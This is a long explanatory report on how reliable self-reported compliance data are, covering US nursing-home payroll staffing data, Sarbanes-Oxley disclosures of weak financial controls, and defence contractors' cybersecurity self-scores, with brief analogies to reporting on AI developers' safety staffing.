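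The current instructions are in CMS's *Electronic Staffing Data Submission Payroll-Based Journal Long-Term Care Facility Policy Manual* (2025). The process has five steps:

1. The home gives every worker, including agency and contract staff, an ID number that contains no personal information.
2. For each calendar day, it records the hours it paid that person to work under one of 40 job codes, some of them optional. It leaves out holidays, sick leave, training and at least half an hour per full shift for meals.
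3. It uploads the hours from its payroll software or types them in, no later than 45 days after the end of each quarter. The system rejects anything later.
4. CMS works out how many residents the home had each day from the medical assessments that homes already file, and divides the hours by that number.
5. CMS publishes the results, uses them in the star ratings and audits some homes. A home that submitted false data gets the lowest staffing rating.

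The main measure is hours per resident per day:

hours per resident per day = nursing hours reported for the day ÷ residents that day

Nursing hours include those of registered nurses (who have the most training), licensed practical nurses (about a year of training) and aides (a few months). Suppose a home has 80 residents, and each staff member works an eight-hour shift, which counts as 7.5 hours after the meal break.

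| Staff | On Wednesday | Hours per resident | On Sunday | Hours per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 6 | 0.56 | 3 | 0.28 |
| Licensed practical nurses | 10 | 0.94 | 9 | 0.84 |
| Aides | 24 | 2.25 | 20 | 1.88 |
| Total | 40 | 3.75 | 32 | 3.00 |

If every weekday is like Wednesday and Saturday is like Sunday, the home averages 3.54 hours over the week. A family that saw only this average wouldn't know that the home has half as many registered nurses at the weekend.

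The result also depends on the counting rules. If the home included meal breaks, its Wednesday figure would be 4.0 instead of 3.75. If it later stopped counting them, staffing would appear to fall by about 6%, even though the same people were in the building.

### What the payroll data revealed

In July 2018, KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’* compared self-reported and payroll-based staffing figures for more than 14,000 homes. Seven in ten had lower staffing in the payroll data, and the average decrease was 12%. A quarter of homes reported at least one day without a registered nurse in the last three months of 2017, although Medicare requires one for eight hours every day.

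CMS discouraged the comparison because the two methods covered different periods and counted hours differently. David Gifford of the American Health Care Association, which represents nursing homes, likened it to comparing Fahrenheit with Celsius. The objection has some force, since excluding meal breaks might alone account for half of the 12% at a home that had previously counted them. But David Grabowski, a Harvard health policy professor, considered the comparison worthwhile because CMS used both sets of figures for the same purpose.

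The payroll data also showed problems at homes that had reported honestly. Beechtree, a home in Ithaca, New York, had similar average staffing in its self-reports and its payroll data, and a four-star staffing rating. But its staffing ranged from one aide for every eight residents on its best day to one for every 18 on its worst.

Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019) studied these daily changes more closely in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*, using a year of payroll data. The data covered 15,399 homes from April 2017 to March 2018, according to *Staggering 75 of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* in the trade publication McKnight's. As in the KFF analysis, 70% of homes had reported higher staffing under the old system. The discrepancy was largest at for-profit homes and smallest at government-run ones.

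The researchers also compared each home's staffing with the level CMS expected given its residents' medical needs. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), 54% of homes met the expected total on less than 20% of days. For registered nurses, 91% of homes met the expected level on less than 60% of days. CMS used these expected levels in its rating system, but they weren't legally binding. Homes came much closer to meeting the legal requirement, with 96% having a registered nurse on site for eight hours on 80% of days.

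In *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (2019), Williams, Zheng and White of the research firm Abt Associates tracked about 15,650 homes and found that staffing was 17% lower at weekends than on weekdays, and registered nurse staffing was 38% lower. Gifford argued that homes need fewer staff at weekends because there are fewer activities and more visiting relatives. David Stevenson, one of Grabowski's co-authors, pointed out that residents still have to dress, wash and eat.

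### Extra staff during inspections

Geng and her colleagues also found that staffing rose in the two weeks around an inspection. Chen and Dillender measured the increase in over 15,000 homes from 2017 to 2019 by comparing each home's staffing near an inspection with its staffing at other times, adjusting for month and day of the week.

The increase peaked on the day before the inspection ended. Nurses worked 10.2 more hours than usual across the home (8.0%), and aides worked 6.6 more (3.4%). Total staff hours rose by 5.9%, about a fifth of the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The day after the inspectors left, staffing was back to normal or slightly below. Most of the extra nursing hours came from the homes' own employees, probably through additional shifts.

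The homes also reduced the number of residents. Admissions fell by 9% on the peak day, while temporary discharges, mostly to hospitals, rose by 4%. Either change raises the ratio of staff to residents without adding staff.

The 5.9% increase is about half the 12% gap KFF found, so extra staff at inspection time probably explain only part of the gap. But homes may have had a stronger reason to add staff in earlier years, when staffing in the two weeks before an inspection determined their staffing rating. Chen and Dillender also lacked reliable start dates for the inspections, so they couldn't establish how much of the increase came before the inspectors arrived.

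Homes still added staff for inspectors after the switch to payroll data, but this helped their staffing rating much less because the rating now covers the whole quarter. Grabowski suggested that inspectors use the data to check whether the staffing they see is typical. He did not call for penalizing homes that bring in extra people.

### What payroll records miss

Pay records are better evidence of how long people worked than of what they did. CMS tells homes to report each employee's hours under that person's main role, even if the employee also helps with other tasks. If a nurse changes roles completely during the day, the home can split the hours, such as four as a manager and four on the ward. Some aides also cook and clean, and the home has to estimate how much of their time went on care. Pay records wouldn't show whether that estimate was right. A regulator checking an AI developer's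 safety headcount against payroll would have the same difficulty with engineers who split their time between safety and other work.

Other rules can make staffing look lower than it was. If a salaried nurse works ten hours but the home pays for eight, the home reports eight. It also deducts a meal break even if the nurse worked through it. McKnight's notes that about four in five nursing-home employees are paid by the hour, so the salary rule affects a minority of staff.

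Some homes file data that CMS can't use. In 2018 CMS left more than 1,000 homes unrated because of anomalies in their data or because they were too new. KFF Health News' *Trying To Protect Seniors, The Most Vulnerable, From Formidable Foe Florence* counts nearly 1,400 homes that either reported too few registered nurses or failed to provide reliable staffing data. Data were still missing for 22% of homes in late 2020 and 13% in early 2023, according to *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* (Petterson, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which drew on payroll and other sources.

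Petterson and colleagues also found a gap in the staff turnover measure that CMS added to the star ratings in July 2022, along with one for weekend staffing. The turnover measure leaves out anyone who works fewer than 120 hours in their first 90 days. CMS wanted to exclude people who only cover an occasional shift, but the rule also excludes new employees who quit within weeks. By 2022–23 it was excluding 45% of nursing hires. When the researchers counted everyone, only 30% of homes stayed in the same tenth of the turnover ranking, though the broader measure was no better at predicting residents' health. Outsiders can calculate alternative measures like this one because CMS publishes the hours of each anonymous employee.

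Homes also responded to the threshold that CMS chose. In 2018 CMS announced that it would give one star for staffing to any home with seven or more days in a quarter without a registered nurse. The inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG) found that 27% fewer homes then reported days with no registered nurse, but 7% more reported days with some registered nurse time but less than the required eight hours. The inspector general considered this an overall improvement, which is reasonable because having a nurse for four hours is better than having none. However, a home could avoid the downgrade without providing the eight hours that the law requires.

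The same review found that about 900 homes, or 7%, were below required staffing on 16 to 29 days in 2018. Nearly two-thirds of all the days below the requirement were on weekends. CMS had this information, but HHS OIG found that CMS did not use the payroll data to enforce the daily requirements. As with the Navy's expired certifications, better reporting revealed the shortfall but did not force anyone to fix it.

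The least reliable part of the calculation may be the estimate of how much care residents need. When payments or ratings depend on how a home's staffing compares with its residents' needs, the home can improve its result by recording residents as healthier than they are. Suppose residents need 4.0 hours of care a day and the home provides 3.6, or 90%. If the home records their needs as 3.6 hours, it reaches 100% without hiring anyone, and its payroll records are still accurate.

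A recent reform in Illinois gave nursing homes an incentive to understate residents' needs. The state offered homes up to $38.68 a day for each Medicaid resident, depending on staffing relative to those needs. Olenski, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Health Impacts of Nursing Home Staffing* that residents in the affected homes seemed to become more independent in tasks such as dressing and eating. They warn that the homes may simply have recorded lower needs to get larger bonuses.

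### Whether more staff means better care

The Illinois reform also provides evidence on whether staffing affects health. It increased nurse staffing by 12.2%, and the share of residents who went to hospital within 90 days fell by 0.51 percentage points, or about 4%, compared with similar homes in other states. Hospital stays are harder to manipulate than a home's own assessments. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.01 points to a fall of 1.01 points.

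Comparing well-staffed homes with badly staffed ones is less informative, because the homes may also differ in their managers, finances and how ill their residents are. *Relationship between Nursing Home Staffing and Health Outcomes Revisited* describes the literature as mixed, with more staff associated with better care in some studies but not others.

The strongest evidence comes from Denmark, where a change in the law reduced the number of nurses for reasons unrelated to the quality of care. In 1994 the government began offering parents up to a year of leave for each child aged eight or under. Many nurses took it, and employers couldn't find enough replacements. *The Returns to Nursing* (Friedrich and Hackmann, 2017) compared counties and types of employer that lost more nurses with those that lost fewer. It estimated that the programme reduced nurse employment by 12% and increased deaths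 in nursing homes among people aged 85 and over by 13%.

One likely reason is that doctors rely heavily on nurses' recommendations when deciding which residents of these homes to send to hospital. After the reform, the sickest residents were less likely to go, and more residents died of heart and lung conditions that a hospital could have treated. In the published version, Friedrich and Hackmann (2021) put the loss of nurses at 10% in nursing homes and 15% in hospitals. They again found a large increase in nursing-home deaths but no evidence of one in hospitals, where doctors make more of the decisions. A nurse shortage can therefore do far more damage in one setting than in another.

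The Danish result is specific to nurses. Homes were able to replace the nursing assistants who took leave, so total staff hours would have understated the problem. If the 80-resident home replaced two of its six registered nurses with aides, it would still report 3.75 hours per resident on a Wednesday. The change would appear only in the separate figure for registered nurses, which would fall from 0.56 to 0.38.

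Inspection ratings were also useful, even though homes added staff for inspections. Chen and Dillender used the distance from patients' homes to highly rated nursing homes to separate a nursing home's effect from the health of the people who choose it. Staying in a highly rated home reduced deaths within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. The relationship was stronger among homes that increased their staffing less for inspections. A measure that many homes inflate can still help rank them, but it is a poor way to judge whether a particular home meets a fixed standard.

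### The minimum-staffing rule

CMS had long resisted setting a fixed standard for total staffing. In 2016 it said it preferred homes to plan their own staffing around residents' needs. The Biden administration reversed this in 2024 with a rule requiring at least 3.48 hours of direct care per resident per day. The example home's weekly average of 3.54 hours would meet that minimum, but its staffing would fall below it every weekend.

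Consumer Voice (2026), which campaigns for residents, called the minimum modest. It was below the national average and 37 minutes short of the 4.1 hours that a 2001 study for CMS had found necessary to avoid an increased risk of harm. Nursing-home companies said that they couldn't find or afford the staff and that some homes would close. Industry groups sued immediately.

The rule never took effect. Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that Congress delayed it by ten years in 2025 and that the Trump administration then moved to repeal it. In March 2026 the institute's director, Rachel Werner, and colleagues published a study of earlier state staffing minimums, covering nearly 6,900 homes in 22 states over 14 years. The state minimums had raised staffing without causing closures. Labour costs rose by about $273,000 a year per home, but net patient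 revenue rose by $546,000. Werner, who had formally opposed the repeal, could not fully explain the extra revenue. State minimums also varied and may have been easier to meet than the federal one, so the study weakens but does not disprove the industry's prediction.

The reporting duty remained in force, and the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Payroll-Based Journal (PBJ) Submission Deadline Reminder* lists 14 February 2026 as the deadline for homes to file their data for the last three months of 2025. Reporting requires some clerical work, while the minimum could have required a home to hire nurses. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, had supported the move to payroll data, though it warned against judging homes on staffing alone. Congress had also written the reporting duty into law, whereas CMS had set the 3.48-hour minimum by regulation, which a later administration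 could try to withdraw.

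## Listed companies that must disclose weaknesses in their financial controls

Companies that sell shares to the American public must report whether their financial controls are good enough to catch serious errors in their accounts. This is harder to verify than a nursing home's reported hours, which an auditor can check against pay records. A company whose controls fall short must say so in its annual report, where investors, lenders and rivals can read it.

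### How the duty works

Financial controls are the routine checks that keep a company's accounts accurate and its money safe. For example, one employee approves a payment and another signs the cheque. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and other firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, enforces the act. According to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), Section 404(a) requires a company's managers to assess the controls at the end of each financial year and publish the result. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to attest to that assessment.

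Managers can't call the controls effective if they have found a "material weakness". This is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that creates a reasonable possibility that the company won't prevent or catch a material misstatement in its accounts in time. A misstatement is material if it is big enough to matter to investors. The original definition required only a more than remote chance of such a misstatement.

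Suppose a company earns $50 million a year before tax, and its auditor treats errors above 5% of that, or $2.5 million, as material. One accountant values all the company's currency contracts, and nobody else understands them well enough to check her work. If she could plausibly make a $4 million mistake, the company has a material weakness, even if she has never made one. If her mistakes couldn't exceed $200,000, it doesn't, unless similar gaps elsewhere could add up to a material error. The company has to describe the gap but, unlike an Army unit, doesn't have to measure its staff against an official requirement.

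### Too few qualified accountants

Staff shortages were among the most common weaknesses in the early disclosures. In *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, Ge and McVay (2005) studied 261 companies that reported at least one material weakness between August 2002 and November 2004. They searched annual reports for the relevant terms, added cases from a trade publication, and sorted the resulting 493 weaknesses by type. Section 404 wasn't yet in force during this period, but another part of the act already required executives to certify their conclusions about the controls in each quarterly and annual report.

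The largest group, with 119, concerned particular accounts such as inventory or income tax. The next largest, with 82, concerned staffing and training. One company in this group reported "inadequate qualified staffing and resources", which had kept it from resolving accounting questions promptly and reviewing its work on time. Another company, which Ge and McVay put in a different group, had no full-time chief financial officer with experience of SEC rules and reinsurance.

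Ge and McVay concluded that most of the weaknesses stemmed from a lack of accounting resources. The count of 82 probably understates how often staffing was the problem, because other kinds of weakness could also come from it. Some companies had so few accountants that they gave one person two conflicting tasks, and weaknesses in complicated accounts often came from a lack of technical expertise. Many companies said they planned to hire more people and increase training.

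The companies that disclosed weaknesses were also smaller and less profitable than other public companies. Their median market value was $131 million, compared with $235 million for the rest, and their median return on assets was −3%, compared with 1%. A struggling company may not have the money for enough accountants, but its auditor may also look harder for problems, as Ge and McVay point out.

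The study relied on the companies' own explanations, which can be incomplete. Symbol Technologies, for example, shipped excess products to increase its reported sales, but it attributed its weakness to a process for recording revenue that needed too much manual work and depended on several departments. The SEC described the company as "obsessed with meeting financial projections", a problem that more accountants might not have fixed.

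### Weaknesses that companies didn't report

Ge and McVay could study only companies that had disclosed a weakness. To find companies that hadn't, Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, looked at companies that had restated their accounts, meaning that they had corrected published figures. Rice and Weber kept the cases in which they could establish that the company had a control weakness at the time of the error, then checked whether the control report issued with the original accounts had disclosed it.

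Only 32.4% of the companies had warned of weaknesses in their financial controls. Most of the companies, along with their auditors, had reported that the controls were effective. The share that gave a warning fell over time, so Rice and Weber caution that a decline in reported weaknesses may not mean controls have improved.

Some of the companies that didn't disclose their weaknesses may not have known about them, but the pattern suggests that incentives also mattered. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money, were large, or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. They were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health, had a history of control problems, or had recently changed managers or auditors. A new manager can blame a weakness on a predecessor, much as newly arrived American units gave low ratings to the foreign forces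 they worked with.

*Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* found a similar pattern in reports for 2004, the first year of Section 404. It compared 344 companies that admitted weaknesses in their first report with 56 that admitted them only in an amended one. Large companies, clients of the four biggest audit firms and companies that paid their auditors relatively more for other services were more likely to be among the 56. The evidence on audit firms is mixed. Ge and McVay found that companies with large auditors were more likely to disclose weaknesses, but the result disappeared when they looked only at the biggest four.

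Rice and Weber's figure of 32.4% covers only companies that restated their accounts. A company that finds a weakness may do extra checks, catch the error before publication and never need to restate. Leaving out such companies would make companies with weak controls look more secretive than they are. But the sample also leaves out companies whose errors nobody has discovered, which would have the opposite effect. Rice and Weber acknowledge that their results might not hold for weaknesses that don't lead to a restatement.

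### What happened to companies that stayed silent

By law, executives who knowingly certify a false report face a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison. According to Global Compliance News (2015), *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between 14 November 2004, when Section 404 took effect, and the end of 2010. Of these, 134 had reported control weaknesses before announcing the restatement and 525 had not.

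The researchers found that, after a restatement, companies that had reported weaknesses were more likely to face shareholder lawsuits and to lose their managers and auditors than companies that had stayed silent about theirs. The results for SEC sanctions were similar but weaker. The researchers suggest that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they were unaware of it. Shareholders who sue can use the disclosure to prove what the managers knew, but if the company stayed silent, they need other evidence.

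This doesn't prove that the disclosures caused the penalties, since the companies that disclosed may have had more serious problems. The study also couldn't count companies that disclosed a weakness, fixed it and avoided a restatement. Disclosing a weakness might still be the safer choice for a manager overall. But if the accounts later proved wrong, having warned investors offered no visible protection, at least up to 2010.

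The UConn School of Business' *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015) describes a lack of enforcement. The researchers argue that the SEC could punish false control reports under existing law, which bans untrue statements about material facts. In a release from the American Accounting Association, they concede that strict enforcement would be hard because judging controls involves a lot of discretion. A report that leaves out a weakness may not show whether the manager overlooked it or concealed it. Ege, who co-wrote a later study of control weaknesses and fraud, thought his results might explain why some companies are reluctant to report weaknesses. He told the American Accounting Association (2017) that regulators had a further reason to penalise companies that fail to report them.

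### What an auditor adds

Smaller companies don't need an auditor's attestation. Size depends mainly on public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. In 2010 Congress exempted companies with a float below $75 million, as GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) explains. It later exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC also exempted most companies with annual revenue below $100 million, according to *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, since updated). The percentages in the table come from the SEC, and the restatement figures leave out newly listed companies with the five-year exemption.

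| | Large companies | Medium-sized companies | Small companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public float | $700 million or more | $75 million to $700 million | Below $75 million, or below $700 million with low revenue |
| Auditor must attest | Yes | Yes, unless newly listed | No |
| Managers reported ineffective controls, 2021–24 | 5.2% | 15.7% | 41.8% |
| Managers reported ineffective controls four years in a row | 0.4% | 4.2% | 24.9% |
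| Restated accounts for a material error, 2021–23 | 1.6% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

Small companies report far more weaknesses than large ones, so many managers are willing to admit problems without an auditor's attestation. The comparison can't isolate the auditor's effect, because small companies also find it harder to employ enough accountants. Rice and Weber found that large companies were less likely to report the weaknesses they had, so the true difference in controls may be narrower. Disclosure alone often doesn't lead to repairs. A quarter of small companies reported ineffective controls for four years running.

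SEC staff found only two cases in their entire database where managers and auditors publicly disagreed after both had assessed the same controls. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because an auditor who finds a weakness tells the managers, who can then add it to their own report or fix it before the end of the year. If they fix it, it may never appear in the annual assessment. Published reports therefore do not show much of what an auditor contributes.

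Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that companies exempt from having an auditor check their financial controls saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They compared how fees had risen since 2003 at exempt and non-exempt companies (freewritings.law, 2018). But some exempt companies misreported their controls and left the weaknesses unfixed, which reduced operating performance by an estimated $719 million. The failure to disclose also delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value.

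The loss in performance alone was nearly twice the savings in fees. Adding the $935 million would overstate the cost, because that figure mainly reflects when the bad news came out. Investors who sold beforehand avoided a loss that the buyers then suffered. The costs and savings also fell on different companies, since every exempt company could save on fees but only some misreported. The estimates depend on identifying the companies that misreported, few of which would have announced it.

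Managers' own assessments of their controls seem to help even without an auditor's. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* studied companies with a market value below $150 million. After the smallest ones had to start assessing their controls, their risk of material misstatements fell more than it did at slightly larger companies that also needed an auditor's assessment. The smallest companies may have had more room to improve, so an auditor might still have helped them. The drop suggests that some managers hadn't looked closely at their controls until they had to report on them.

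*Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?* (Mithu Dey and Sullivan, 2012) found that small companies pay proportionately more for the internal control audit than larger companies do. The paper treats this as some support for the exemption, but it doesn't show that the cost exceeded the benefits.

### The 2026 proposal to exempt more companies

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to limit mandatory attestation to companies that have a public float of at least $2 billion and have filed public reports for at least five years. This would exempt about 81% of public companies, which account for only about 6.5% of the market's total public float, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*. Managers at every public company would still have to assess their own controls (Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*).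 The SEC could adopt the change as early as the first half of 2027 (Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework*).

The SEC wants to make it cheaper for companies to go public and stay public. The number of companies filing its standard domestic reports fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. The agency acknowledges that studies disagree about how much regulation contributed to the decline. It also accepts that attestation makes managers' reports more reliable and can uncover weaknesses they missed.

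Georgiev (2026), a law professor, told the SEC that about 1,600 companies would no longer need an attestation, a 58% reduction. One of them, GE Vernova, is an energy company with about 75,000 employees and a public float of $144 billion. It would become exempt because it has reported separately from its former parent for less than five years. An AI developer that listed its shares under the proposed rules could also go five years without an attestation, whatever its size.

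*SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that audit firms could lose more than $400 million in fees. That would be about $250,000 for each of 1,600 companies, which is minor for GE Vernova but might pay for two or three accountants at a smaller company. The audit firms are lobbying to protect this income, so they have an interest in emphasising the benefits of attestation.

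### South Korea's count of control staff

An American company has to disclose a shortage of accountants only if it amounts to a material weakness or contributes to one. In South Korea, listed companies have to disclose how many employees work on financial controls, whether or not they have a problem. Investors can therefore compare staffing at similar companies before any of them discloses a weakness.

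Choi, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of human resource investment in internal control on the disclosure*, used these figures to calculate control staff as a share of all employees, for whole companies and for individual departments. They took this share as a measure of how much a company had invested in its controls, and found that companies with a larger share were less likely to disclose control weaknesses.

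The result gives some support for using staffing figures as an early warning. Larger teams should also be better at finding weaknesses, which would tend to increase the number they disclose, so the true benefit could be greater than the measured one. However, companies that hire more control staff may also have better managers or software, which could explain part of the result. The study also measured only disclosed weaknesses, and some companies may have concealed theirs, as many American companies did.

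The number of control staff also depends on the kind of company. Choi, Lee and Sonu (2013), in *Determinants of human resource investment in internal controls*, studied 1,352 listed Korean companies from 2005 to 2008. Larger and more complex companies had more control staff, as did members of family-run conglomerates (chaebols). Fast-growing companies had fewer, though they may have needed more because new products and offices bring new transactions to check. The Korean rule requires companies to report how many control staff they have, but not how many they need.

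Later Korean studies suggest that the experience of control staff matters as well as their number. Lee (2019), in *The effect of internal control environment on the value relevance of earnings*, found that qualified control staff with more work experience made the controls more effective and gave investors more reason to trust the accounts. *The Effect of Human Resource Investment in Internal Control on Unfaithful Disclosure* found that companies whose disclosure staff had more experience were less likely to be officially listed for reporting important business matters late or inaccurately.

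## Defence suppliers that scored their own cybersecurity

Since late 2020, American defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified military information, such as engineering drawings, have had to assess their own computer systems against 110 security requirements and send the Defense Department a single score. Their contracts already required these protections, and the scores were supposed to show which companies had them.

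### How the scoring works

The requirements come from Special Publication 800-171 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the federal government. They include rules on passwords, access to files and the response to break-ins. Like Army units, contractors can't change the list, but they judge for themselves whether they meet each requirement.

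According to Secureframe's *DoD Assessment Methodology*, a guide from a compliance-software company, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each unmet requirement, depending on how important the requirement is for security. It gets partial credit in only a few cases. A contractor that meets none of the requirements scores −203.

Suppose two contractors each fail 13 requirements.

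| | Contractor A | Contractor B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet five-point requirements | 4 | 13 |
| Unmet three-point requirements | 3 | 0 |
| Unmet one-point requirements | 6 | 0 |
| Points lost | 35 | 65 |
| Score | 75 | 45 |

Both meet 88% of the requirements, but B gets a lower score because its gaps are more serious. The score still doesn't identify the gaps, since another contractor could also get 75 by failing seven five-point requirements and nothing else.

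The contractor enters its score in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. Under a contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), it also gives the date by which it expects to score 110, based on its plan for closing the gaps. An assessment normally remains current for three years, according to a *NIST Requirement Notice* for recipients of defence funding.

The government can also do its own assessment through the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC). Slides from DIBCAC (2020) call a self-assessment "Basic". In a "Medium" assessment, government staff review the contractor's documents and discuss them with the company. In a "High" assessment, they also watch over the contractor's shoulder to confirm that the protections work.

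### How self-scores compared with outside assessments

Much of the public evidence on the accuracy of self-scores comes from legal settlements. The largest discrepancy among three recent cases was at LOGZONE, an Alabama company that provided logistics to the Navy. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026) reports that LOGZONE gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021. Government assessors gave it −170 in February 2024.

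| Contractor | Self-score | Outside assessment | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOGZONE | 110 (October 2021) | −170 (February 2024) | Government |
| MORSECORP | 104 (January 2021) | −142 (July 2022) | Consultant |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | No valid score, according to the government | Equivalent to −59 (November 2018) and 21 (September 2024) | Consultants |

The government alleged that LOGZONE had lacked required protections since May 2021, before the company reported its perfect score, although its security could also have deteriorated in the 28 months between the two assessments. LOGZONE paid $507,144 to settle, and the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* notes that there was no finding of liability.

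These cases can't show how accurate the average self-score is, because companies with accurate scores are unlikely to appear in fraud settlements. A 2019 audit by the DoD Office of Inspector General sampled 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more, and assessed nine of those 26. It found that contractors weren't consistently applying the required protections. However, the sample was not statistical and the audit predates the scoring system, so it doesn't provide an error rate for self-scores either.

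Surveys cover more companies but rely on what those companies say. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) describes a survey that CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, commissioned from a research firm. The average self-score rose from +33 in 2025 to +51 in 2026. According to MeriTalk, it had been negative in each of the three years before 2025, with a low of −25 in 2022. Yet Cybersecurity Dive reports that the share of contractors with high confidence in their self-assessed readiness fell from 94% in 2024 to 65% in 2026.

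Contractors may have lost confidence because they learned how much evidence an assessor would want and realised they didn't have it, so the loss doesn't prove that the scores became less accurate. Only 1% considered themselves fully ready for an assessment.

According to Smith (2026), in *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*, CyberSheath's 2025 report also found that 69% of contractors claimed to comply based on a self-assessment. If all of them had scored 110, the other 31% would have had to average about −138 for the overall average to be +33. More likely, many companies claimed to comply without meeting every requirement.

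Some suppliers may have thought that a plan to meet the requirements was enough. The DoD Office of Inspector General wrote in a later report that contractors must implement the 110 requirements or develop a plan to do so. But in the MORSECORP case, the Justice Department said the company's contracts required it to implement all of them.

### The MORSECORP case

MORSECORP, or MORSE, is a software company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that worked for the Army and Air Force. In January 2021 it scored its own cybersecurity at 104 out of 110. A company with that score could be missing as few as two requirements.

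In July 2022 a cybersecurity consultant told MORSE that its score was actually −142, but MORSE left the 104 in the government's database. To score −142, a company has to fail at least 51 requirements, because each failure takes at most five points off the maximum of 110.

Kevin Berich, MORSE's head of security, sued the company and its chief executive on the government's behalf in January 2023, according to Foley (2025). In March the government subpoenaed the company about its cybersecurity. MORSE corrected its score in June, 11 months after the consultant's warning.

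MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million in March 2025. Unlike LOGZONE, it admitted the main facts, which the Justice Department lists in *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. For more than four years it used an outside email provider without making sure the provider met the government's security standards. Until January 2021 it also had no complete written security plan for each of its systems. It lacked other protections too, and some of those gaps could have left its network open to significant exploitation or the theft of defence information. Berich received $851,000.

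The admissions don't show whether MORSE knew its score of 104 was wrong when it submitted it. The evidence that it knew is much clearer after July 2022, because by then the company had the consultant's figure. Crowell's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls this the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its self-score promptly after a lower outside assessment.

### Liability under the False Claims Act

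The government brought these cases under the False Claims Act, a law passed during the Civil War to stop suppliers from cheating the government. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money can owe up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, so a contractor that avoids checking its security can still be liable.

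The act also lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf. They file the complaint under seal, so it stays secret while the government investigates and decides whether to join the case. A successful whistleblower gets 15% to 30% of the money recovered, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, the firm that represented Berich. Berich received 18.5%, according to Alston & Bird. The reward matters because the people who know most about a company's security gaps usually work there and have a lot to lose by reporting them.

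The ILC case also began with a security manager. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million in November 2026, including $2.35 million to their former director of cybersecurity. The government alleged that ILC Astrospace had filed no current assessment for almost four years and that ILC Dover's assessment did not meet the rules. The companies did not admit liability, and the government did not allege a specific breach.

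MORSE was liable because it billed the government under contracts that required the security protections. The government said MORSE knew it hadn't provided them. A company that submitted a false score but never asked for federal money would not normally have made a false claim.

An AI developer that overstates the number of its evaluators in a safety-resource report might mislead the regulator, but it isn't asking the government for payment, so the reporting law would need its own penalties. It would also need its own reward if legislators wanted to pay whistleblowers. A developer that sells models to the government could be liable under the False Claims Act if its contract required accurate reports and the false information was material to payment.

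The act can also make outside assessments risky for a company. In both the MORSE and ILC cases, consultants' findings were evidence of what managers knew. A cautious manager might avoid hiring a consultant, although reckless disregard is no defence. The Justice Department tries to counter this by giving credit to companies that come forward. Greenberg Traurig describes how Aero Turbine and the private-equity firm Gallant disclosed their own alleged violations, cooperated and fixed the problems, then settled for $1.75 million. It is hard to know how much they saved, because the violations differed from those in the other cases.

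### Certification and conditional status

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, developed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to verify contractors' claims and began introducing it in November 2025. Butzel Long's *More CMMC Concerns Highlighted In The New GAO Report* (2026) describes three levels.

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Assessment |
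|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | By the contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | By the contractor or an outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical sensitive information | The 110, plus protections against advanced attackers | By the government |

The contract determines whether a Level 2 supplier may assess itself. The original timetable would have brought in outside certification more widely from 10 November 2026.

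At Level 2, a company must affirm its compliance after each assessment and then every year, or its assessment lapses, according to the Department of War. A senior officer must make the affirmation. An annual affirmation could have shortened the delay at MORSE. If one had been due in January 2023, the officer would have had to explain why the company still reported 104 when its consultant had found −142. A false affirmation would also have given the government more evidence.

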